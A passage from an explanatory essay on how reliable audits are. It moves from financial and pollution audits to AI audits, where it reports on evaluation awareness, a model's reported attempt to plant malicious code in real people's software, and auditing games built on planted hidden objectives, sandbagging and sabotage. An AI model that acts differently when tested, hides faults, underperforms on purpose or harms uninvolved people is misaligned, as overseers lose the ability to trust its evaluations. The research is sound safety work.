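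By 1933, long before anyone modelled auditing as a game, auditors recognised that a sampling plan shouldn't be too regular, because a dishonest manager could work around it. Fellingham, Newman and Patterson later constructed an example in which the auditor does best by choosing at random between two sample sizes. No single sample size is best in that case, whereas the audit risk model always produces one. Random selection stops a manager from hiding a false invoice among items the auditor never checks, but it doesn't help the auditor detect a convincing forgery.

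Shibano's *Assessing Audit Risk from Errors and Irregularities* (1990) keeps the familiar formula but applies it twice, with one set of inherent, control and detection risks for accidental misstatements and another for intentional ones. To make this workable, Shibano assumes that the person committing the fraud can't override the company's controls. Cook objects that a large enough fraud must override them. An auditor using the two formulas could also mistake a dishonest company for a careless one and apply the wrong formula.

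Measures that reduce the risk of missing an error may raise the risk of missing a fraud. In Cook's own model, a manager can commit fraud in accounts that also contain random errors, and the auditor has to divide the work between looking for fraud and looking for errors. Making in-depth tests cheaper reduces the equilibrium fraud rate, but making ordinary tests cheaper may increase it, presumably because the auditor then relies more on ordinary tests.

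These models require figures that nobody has for how much each side loses under each outcome, and they assume that both sides calculate perfectly and know that the other does too. Fellingham and Newman themselves expected game theory to be just as hard to apply as its predecessor. When Matsumura and Tucker had people play an auditing game over several rounds, the audit fee should in theory have made no difference, but a higher fee led to more testing and more detected fraud in the early rounds and less of both towards the end. The models are more useful for showing that a detection rate measured on accidental errors doesn't apply to fraud than for supplying a better rate.

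### An auditor who finds the fault and says nothing

*Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Discovery depends on the auditor's skill and effort, and reporting depends on the auditor's independence from the client. A pass can therefore mean that the auditor found nothing or that the auditor found something and left it out, and the opinion looks the same in both cases.

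In Leslie's example, the auditor's tests together miss 10% of the errors that get past the company's controls. If the auditor also fails to report 10% of the errors found, 19% go unreported in total. With a 25% prior probability of a fault, this nearly doubles the posterior risk, from 1.0% to 1.9%. Even with perfect tests, this auditor would leave 10% of the errors unreported.

The obvious motive for silence is that the client usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. SEC staff mention clients who press for lower fees or insist on tight deadlines, and accounting firms that want high client satisfaction ratings or evaluate their staff in ways that discourage scepticism. A client who dislikes an auditor's report can look for a more lenient auditor the following year. (Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, so a change like that of the social network X under the EU's Digital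 Services Act doesn't by itself reveal the motive.)

Nobody can measure an auditor's silence from audit reports alone. Measuring it requires a second, independent measurement of whatever the auditor measured, which financial audits rarely have.

### The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose its own auditor and negotiated the price.

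The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers assigned about half at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
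- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who wanted to protect a client without attracting attention would presumably report figures in that range.

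Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings were within the limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The difference of 29 percentage points is the joint risk, the share of all readings that were wrong passes. The posterior risk, the share of passes that were wrong, is higher, at roughly a third, because it counts only the readings that passed. Auditors reported only about a third of the violations that the repeat readings found.

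Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the same calculation, about 8% of passes were still wrong. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the reduction was still 19 points after Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this. Some misreporting continued, with 39% of auditors' boiler smoke readings falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings.

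Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came largely from the same firms working under different rules, rather than from honest firms joining the new system while dishonest ones stayed out.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. Capping a few extreme readings from the old system reduces that difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so plants slightly over them had less to fear from an honest audit.

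### Which change did the work

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the trial can't separate their effects. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have achieved little alone. Repeat readings don't deter an auditor much if the next contract depends on pleasing the plant. Choosing auditors at random doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

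The effect of paying auditors for accuracy is easier to assess because that pay started a year later. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This comparison isn't randomised, and it assumes that nothing else changed for only one group at that moment. But reported pollution had been falling at those plants before the jump, so the timing suggests that the pay mattered. It can't have been the whole cause, because reports under the new system were already higher in the first year, when pay didn't depend on accuracy.

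The evidence for the repeat readings is weaker. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked their work, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again. Higher pay without checking is a less likely explanation, because a firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was visiting, yet it reported differently at the two kinds of plant.

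The trial doesn't show how often auditors found a violation and hid it. An audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and made up the figures. In DeAngelo's terms, those auditors failed at discovery and others failed at reporting, both because their clients didn't want the truth. An auditor who expects to keep quiet about a fault has little reason to pay for the test that would reveal it.

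### Reputation and liability

Auditors also have reasons to report what they find. DeAngelo argued that a large firm has more to lose from hiding a fault, because it may lose the fees of many other clients if it is caught protecting one. On this view, readers can rely on a large firm's opinion even though the client pays for it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the value of reputation in the same market in *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013). They measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The worst firm under-reported by 1.5 standard deviations, but the best showed no measurable bias, which is surprising in a market where accuracy seems to drive clients away.

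Accurate audit firms seem to have survived by serving cleaner plants. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with 12% higher audit fees and 22% fewer costly penalties for the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator they had nothing to hide. The result for fees is not statistically significant, and with only 17 firms even the result for penalties is tentative. If the explanation is right, honest auditors did benefit from their reputation, but only the minority whose clients wanted an honest report. A reader who knew which auditors were accurate could rely on their passes. The head of the regulator said it knew, but an outsider would have had no easy way to find out.

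The other incentive is liability. Shareholders can sue an auditor who missed or hid a fraud, and in the invented case above, doubling the auditor's loss from a missed fraud halves the fraud rate. Matsumura and Tucker's model gives a similar result. But larger penalties don't always help. In Cook's model of accidental errors, trying to encourage hard work by raising one of the costs can be counterproductive. He also notes that courts can impose a large penalty on an auditor whose work met the profession's own standards. Nadeau proposed reducing the damages for auditors who can show that they took proper care, which would give them an incentive to look for fraud.

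Penalties also have to be credible. In Gujarat, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. Neither rule prevented the 29% rate of false passes, and Duflo and colleagues say that auditors had very little oversight. The auditors of large listed companies face PCAOB inspections and investor lawsuits, so the Gujarat rate does not indicate how often they stay silent. It shows how unreliable reporting can become when the client chooses and pays the auditor and hardly anyone checks the work.

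### What an AI developer can conceal

Most audits of AI developers resemble the old system in Gujarat more than the new one. According to Brundage and colleagues, a developer usually grants access to non-public information under a private contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result. A developer with a weak defence against theft can invite auditors to study only its model's answers. If they find a problem there too, the contract may let the developer keep it private. The public then sees only the favourable results, even if every auditor was honest.

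A developer could also give the auditor a different version of the system from the one its customers use. It might add stricter filters to the test copy, or update the product the week after the audit. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has no direct way to tell which version is replying. The auditor can partly check by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and comparing the answers. This is similar to the unannounced visits in Gujarat, but a language model's answers vary by chance, so detecting a small difference between versions takes many prompts. An auditor with deeper access could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested model with one taken from the machines that serve customers.

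Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties to developers, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Only the highest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels would rule out material deception by the developer, and it isn't feasible yet.

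Gujarat's system of paying auditors for accuracy would be hard to copy. A second team there could measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later, and the auditor was scored on the difference between the readings. No second measurement can settle whether an auditor was right about a claim such as "our safeguards stop users from building a weapon".

### Models that recognise a test

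Volkswagen engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced exhaust fumes from the company's diesel cars during the test. An AI model may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without its developer intending it, so an audit can produce a misleading result even when the developer and the auditor are both honest.

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Monitoring models in use may not make up for misleading tests, because several of the properties that make monitoring possible seem to be weakening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported this in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

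The effect of evaluation awareness on a pass depends on whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Let *s* be the chance that a faulty model recognises the audit as a test and behaves well throughout, and let *b* be the chance that the tests miss the fault otherwise. The overall chance of a miss is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

If tests miss 3% of unconcealed faults and the prior risk of a fault is 25%, the risk after a pass is 1.0% when *s*, the chance that a faulty model conceals its fault, is zero. If *s* is 50%, the chance of a miss rises to 51.5% and the risk after a pass to 14.7%. Tests that caught every unconcealed fault would lower that risk only to 14.3%. A sound model can never be more than 1 ÷ *s* times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so here a pass can at most double the odds that the model is sound. Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some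 of them.

Nobody has a reliable figure for *s*. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the closest thing to one, which comes from the AI company Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and another model scored the results. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the scores indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%.

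The 43% does not estimate *s*, because the choice could have been harmless or even made the model look worse. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect. A model without such an effect has "evaluation invariance", meaning that it behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A pass for a fully invariant model would keep its value even if the model recognised every test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

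Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

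A developer might dismiss such a failure on the grounds that the model thought its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count it as important evidence anyway, since a model that wrongly believes its targets are simulated can do the same thing outside a test. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens a pass more than a failure, because a failure still shows the model doing the harmful thing, while a pass may show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

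Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree over whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Repeating the evaluation wouldn't settle this, because the newer models would be expected to pass again under either explanation.

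## How often clean financial audits proved wrong

Financial auditors have been giving opinions for well over a century, so their record is the best evidence of how often audits are wrong. But a mistake appears in that record only if someone later finds it.

A clean opinion is a *wrong pass* if the accounts contained a material misstatement when the auditor signed, even if the auditor worked carefully. An *audit failure* is a wrong opinion that the auditor reached by breaking auditing standards. A *business failure* is the collapse of the company, which can happen even if its accounts are accurate.

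### Wirecard and Silicon Valley Bank

The accounting firm EY gave Wirecard, the German payments company, clean opinions for 2016, 2017 and 2018, according to Compliance Week's *EY Germany receives two-year ban over Wirecard audit work*. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that about €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist, and it filed for bankruptcy three days later. A Munich court has since declared Wirecard's accounts for 2017 and 2018 void.

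Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the Wirecard audits for all three years. It fined the audit firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new public-interest clients, such as listed companies, and fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Seven others had given up their licences, which ended the cases against them. The decision was open to appeal. If it stands, Wirecard was a wrong pass, an audit failure and a business failure.

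Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, two weeks after KPMG signed a clean opinion on its 2022 accounts. The bank owned about $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep until they matured, and accounting rules let it value them at roughly what it had paid. Interest rates had risen since it bought them, so the bonds would have sold for about $15 billion less than their value in the accounts, a loss almost as large as the bank's equity. The notes to the accounts disclosed the lower value. When customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, the bank could not pay.

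If the bank intended to keep its bonds and was able to, its accounts may have been fairly stated and the opinion correct. Critics say KPMG had reason to doubt that it could keep them, or should at least have warned that the bank might not survive. KPMG has stood by its work. Whether the opinion was wrong depends on what KPMG knew, or should have found out, by the day it signed, which the collapse alone doesn't show. Anyone who counts bankruptcies after clean opinions counts this case the same way as Wirecard.

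### Warnings that a company may not survive

American auditors must consider whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business for a year after the date of its accounts. If there is, they add a "going-concern" warning, even when the figures are accurate. In American studies, roughly half of the companies that went bankrupt had no such warning in their last audit report. Most companies that received one were still operating a year later.

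Neither result gives a rate of wrong passes, though both look bad for auditors. A warning expresses doubt and doesn't predict failure. If auditors warned only companies with a 20% chance of failing, and judged that chance perfectly, about four in five of those companies would survive. When a company fails without a warning, the auditor may have made a mistake, or the company may have run into sudden trouble that nobody could have foreseen. Warnings can also help cause a failure, because lenders read them. A warning about Silicon Valley Bank in February might only have started the run on its deposits sooner.

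### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. In 2001 Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including the energy company Enron. After Enron's accounting scandal broke late that year, Andersen's other clients also came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, who didn't want to inherit a scandal, while journalists and investors betting on falling share prices looked for similar frauds. Companies already committing fraud had not expected this scrutiny.

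The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. To turn the comparison into an estimate, they assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. Under those assumptions:

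Share of frauds normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

Based on the study's figures, about 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to restate, or correct accounts they had already published, compared with 117 of the others (4.9%). The second rate is 0.34 times the first, so ordinary scrutiny exposed about a third of what heavy scrutiny did. The best estimate of this ratio, which pools restatements with frauds that auditors exposed, is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45).

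Dyck and colleagues then estimated total misconduct by dividing the misconduct that eventually came to light by 0.33. The figures below are shares of large companies in an average year between 1998 and 2005.

| Type of misconduct | Later exposed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud exposed by auditors | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Cases that led to SEC enforcement | 2.6% | 8% |
| Alleged securities fraud in shareholder lawsuits | 3.4% | 10% |
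| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 13.5% | 41% |

The study assumes that scrutiny exposed everything, which is surely too strong an assumption and makes its estimate of the hidden share too low. Other companies' auditors probably also became more careful after Enron, which would lower the estimate further. The researchers therefore call their result a lower bound.

The estimate is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were as honest as other auditors' clients. The researchers checked eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant sign that Andersen's clients were worse. In 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups had statistically indistinguishable rates of exposed misconduct. This is good evidence that the groups were similar, but another bias is possible. A new auditor who wants a fresh start may insist on correcting a judgement that a reasonable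 auditor could have accepted, which would add restatements even if there were no more hidden errors.

Auditors exposed only 21 of the frauds, about seven of them at former Andersen clients. Leaving out communication and transport companies raises that detection estimate from 0.29 to 0.59. The estimate from restatements is based on 168 cases, and dropping any one industry barely changes it.

Choosing which row of the table to use as the rate of wrong passes is a bigger difficulty. The study's headline figure is the 10% in the row for shareholder lawsuits, but companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved intent. Some involved no accounting error. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, because it had not disclosed that much of its revenue depended on illegal price fixing. An auditor could have been right to pass the accounts in cases of this kind, which made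 up 35% of an earlier set that the same researchers compiled.

The restatement row has the opposite problem, because it includes many errors too small to matter. Dyck and colleagues warn against reading the 41% as severe misreporting, though they call it material in their conclusion. Restatements are also an uncertain guide to trends. The share of companies whose accounts later needed correcting rose from 7.2% in 1998–1999 to 18.3% in 2002–2003, but this may have been because companies made more errors, accounting rules became more complex, or auditors looked harder.

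Other methods give similar or higher figures. Dichev and colleagues surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who estimated that 18% of firms manage earnings to misrepresent their performance. A statistical model by Beneish and colleagues, based on suspicious patterns in accounts, also gives 18% a year. Zakolyukina's model, which covers milder manipulation, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that 6% of the manipulation is detected. The studies define misconduct differently, which probably explains much of this spread.

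Going-concern warnings are a partial check on the Andersen result. Krishnan and colleagues found that the largest audit firms gave these warnings to 5.6% of the large former Andersen clients they took on, compared with 2.3% of similar companies. The ratio of the second rate to the first, 0.41, is close to the estimate from restatements. Among small companies the pattern reversed (6.2% against 14.5%), probably because the largest firms accepted only the healthiest of Andersen's small clients.

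### Who finds fraud first

External auditors were the first to find only about 2% of the frauds in *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. The association's members described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Another 4% of the frauds were discovered by accident.

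The comparison with accidents, which critics of auditors like to quote, is unfair to auditors of company accounts. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, while 90% involved employees stealing or misusing their employer's assets. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial at a large company, and auditors don't have to look for immaterial theft. The frauds that auditors found had a median loss more than three times as high. Some of the victims may not have had an external auditor.

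In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided some of these problems by examining every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They too found that detection did not depend mainly on auditors, investors or the SEC. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts.

Even for large frauds, though, the share that auditors find first is not their detection rate. If an employee reported a fraud in January, the auditor might still have found it in March. The figure also leaves out successful audits in which the auditor found an error and had the company correct it before publication. Frauds that nobody discovered are missing too, because the survey covers only known frauds.

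### What inspectors find in auditors' files

In the United States, PCAOB inspectors review some of the largest firms' audits every year. They record a "Part I.A" deficiency if they believe the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. In 2025 they reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists eight deficient audits, and its *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) lists six. The inspectors found three each at Deloitte and EY. In total, 20 of the 256 audits, or about 8%, were deficient.

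Other auditors did worse. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms. The PCAOB put the rate across all inspected firms at 39% in 2024. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

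Accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. In one of the three EY cases, the auditors relied on schedules the client had prepared for its insurance disclosures without testing whether they were accurate, though they may well have been. The inspectors classed none of the deficient audits at Deloitte, EY or KPMG as having an incorrect opinion. According to *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement.

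That rate, about 0.3%, is far below the 13.5% in the Andersen study, but it is weak evidence that the other 311 sets of accounts were right. Inspectors review only part of each audit. They see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. An inspector who found a convincing forged bank letter in a file would probably believe it, as the auditor had.

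Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate they find should be higher than the rate for all audits. The reports give a rough measure of the difference. In 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 19 of the 192 Big Four audits they picked for risk (10%) and in one of the 64 they picked at random or for a special topic (2%). In 2023 the difference was smaller, with deficiencies in 47 of the 171 audits picked for risk (27%) and 12 of the 59 others (20%).

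The 48 audits that inspectors picked purely at random in 2025 come closest to a fair sample. At most one was deficient, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the deficiency rate is about 9.5% if the four firms are treated as a single population. This limit covers only how often auditors had too little evidence in the parts of the audit that inspectors read. It doesn't measure how often the accounts themselves were wrong.

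The rates also vary more than audit quality plausibly could. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives Big Four rates of 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, 26% in 2022 and 2023, and 20% in 2024. CFO Dive reports that EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in the latest year, credits several years of investment in technology, among other changes.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the latest one in the Big Four's deficiency rate, and notes that the PCAOB published no study to explain it. The PCAOB approved the previous year's four reports on one day but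 the latest four over nine weeks. This might mean that some firms challenged the findings, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. The PCAOB warns that its results may not be comparable over time because it inspects a different mix of audits each year. The published reports don't show whether the falling rate reflects better audits, easier inspections or both.

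### Misstatements that audits prevent

Audits may also discourage managers from misstating their accounts. Counting discovered errors can't measure this effect, just as nobody in Kinney's airport example could count the passengers who left their guns at home. Every listed company must have an audit, so researchers have no unaudited listed companies for comparison.

The best experimental evidence on how audits affect behaviour comes from outside company accounts. In Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken told randomly chosen villages that government auditors were certain to check their road projects, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Missing spending, measured against engineers' independent estimates of what the roads had cost, fell by eight percentage points. In the Gujarat trial, average pollution fell once auditors had reason to report honestly. These experiments show that a credible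 audit can change what people do, but not how much a routine audit deters a finance director who has already experienced many.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) finds that the median loss from fraud is roughly half as large at organisations with surprise audits as at those without, and that the frauds last about half as long. Organisations that arrange surprise audits probably differ in other ways too, and the comparison covers only organisations where a fraud took place, so it doesn't measure how many frauds the audits prevented.

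The Andersen study can't measure deterrence, because it counts only frauds that began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, but it does suggest that even a small deterrent effect would be valuable. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost American shareholders $254 billion in 2004, and that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that tightened auditing after Enron, cost companies about $20 billion a year. If the law cut the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%, it would pay for itself. But the confidence interval around the 10% runs from 7% to 14%, so an improvement of that size would be too small to detect in such data, and the researchers don't claim to know whether it happened.

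### Whether anyone can check a target of a few per cent

Nearly every large listed company gets a clean opinion, so for these companies the formula's audit risk is almost the same as posterior risk. Measuring either risk directly requires knowing which accounts were materially wrong, including those whose errors nobody found.

The restatement data come closest to showing how often clean audits were wrong, at least for large American companies around 2000. On average, 13.5% of these companies had published figures that they later corrected for more than clerical errors. If more than 37% of those corrections were material, more than 5% of audits were wrong passes, even without counting undetected errors. If the true rate of misreporting was 41%, wrong passes would exceed 5% if just one case in eight was material. The study doesn't sort restatements by size, so we can't tell from it whether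 auditors met a 5% target. A much lower rate, such as one wrong pass in a thousand, is very hard to believe for that period, because in an average year 0.8% of companies had alleged frauds under way that auditors themselves later exposed.

To check clean audits properly, a regulator would draw some at random and have a second team repeat them with full access to the company, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. If 59 repeat audits found no material misstatement, the regulator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the passes were wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% were wrong would take 299. If the second team missed half of the misstatements, even the 5% limit would take 119 repeat audits, and no number of repeats would detect forgeries that fool both teams. No audit regulator appears to run such a programme for listed companies. Andersen's collapse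 accidentally led to something similar, but the results describe companies from more than twenty years ago, before the reforms that followed Enron.

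## AI audits scored against planted faults

An auditing game measures the detection risk of an AI audit directly. Researchers train a fault into a model, give the model to auditors and count how often they find the fault. If the researchers also include clean models, they can measure how often auditors wrongly report a fault. Nobody would test a financial audit this way by planting a false invoice in a listed company's accounts.

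### How an auditing game works

The details vary, but a full game has six steps:

1. A red team picks a fault, such as a bias towards one country, and trains a model to have it. The training material may be example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour.
2. The red team checks that the model now shows the fault much more often than the original did.
3. It usually trains the model further, so that the model doesn't admit to the fault when someone asks.
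4. It prepares clean models as decoys, sometimes with harmless oddities that might mislead an auditor.
5. The auditors, or blue team, receive the models with a fixed set of tools and a time limit. They don't know what the red team did.
6. A referee, or another AI model, compares the auditors' conclusions with the truth.

Many published games leave out the decoys, so they can measure how often auditors miss a fault but not how often they see one that isn't there.

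### Games with human auditors

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how it acquired its fault. Chatbots learn partly from a second program, the reward model, which scores their answers. The red team trained the target on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then trained the target to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditor could easily notice chocolate in an odd place, but to win had to find the objective behind all the odd behaviour, which was to exploit the reward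 model's errors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams in an auditing game found the planted fault. With only four teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The game also included no models without a planted fault, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added decoys, and the auditors did far worse. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. The red team built two sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. Of the three clean models, one overused double negatives, one switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and one was a small model padded out to look large.

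The blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three clean models, and it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden ability, so the team correctly flagged Cedar. It also cleared one of the three clean models but still suspected the other two. Its suspicion of Oak fell to 49%, too low to count as a detection, so it judged two of the five models correctly. Later analysis suggests that the same retraining would have exposed Oak on the hacking challenges, but the team ran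 out of time to try it. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Anthropic's pre-release audit did better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and added two clean models. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost in the averages because the clean models also misbehaved in minor ways.

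Three detections out of three is encouraging, but auditors who miss 63% of such saboteurs would still do that well one time in twenty.

### Automated auditors and AuditBench

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, but the AI agents described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* can start afresh as often as researchers like. On the game from Marks and colleagues, an agent working alone found the hidden motive 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. These rates may be inflated, since Anthropic also used the game to develop the agent. A different agent, designed to search broadly for bad behaviour, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through many suspicious conversations to confirm them.

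AuditBench is a much larger set of targets, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They report that the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in reply to about 51% of test prompts before this step, and about 2% after the stronger training.

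The auditor in AuditBench is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, another small Anthropic model. After investigating, it names ten possible behaviours, and it succeeds if any of them matches the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every target with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results were:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
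| Raw text for the model to continue, in automated batches | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, in automated batches | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, in automated batches | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The automated batches mattered more than the techniques. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

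Other tools made the audits worse. Agents that read Petri's reports asked far fewer questions of their own and instead followed up on the suspected problems in those reports. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, so the agents pursued false leads.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the faults were planted. Averaged across tools, it succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

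These figures are not quite detection rates in an auditor's sense, because the agent can never issue a pass. Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, and the agent has to make ten guesses. An auditor who sent a developer ten allegations, only one of them right, would still have to work out which one to believe.

### What inside access was worth

An auditor with outside-only access can send prompts and read the replies. Inside access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a prompt). It may also include permission to retrain the model. A developer can grant inside access without access to the training data, or the reverse.

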